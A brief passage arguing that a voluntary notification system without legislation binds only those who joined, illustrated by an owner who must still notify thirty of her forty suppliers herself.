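Without legislation, even a working system would bind only those who had agreed to it. If ten of an owner's forty suppliers had joined, she would still have to notify the other thirty herself.
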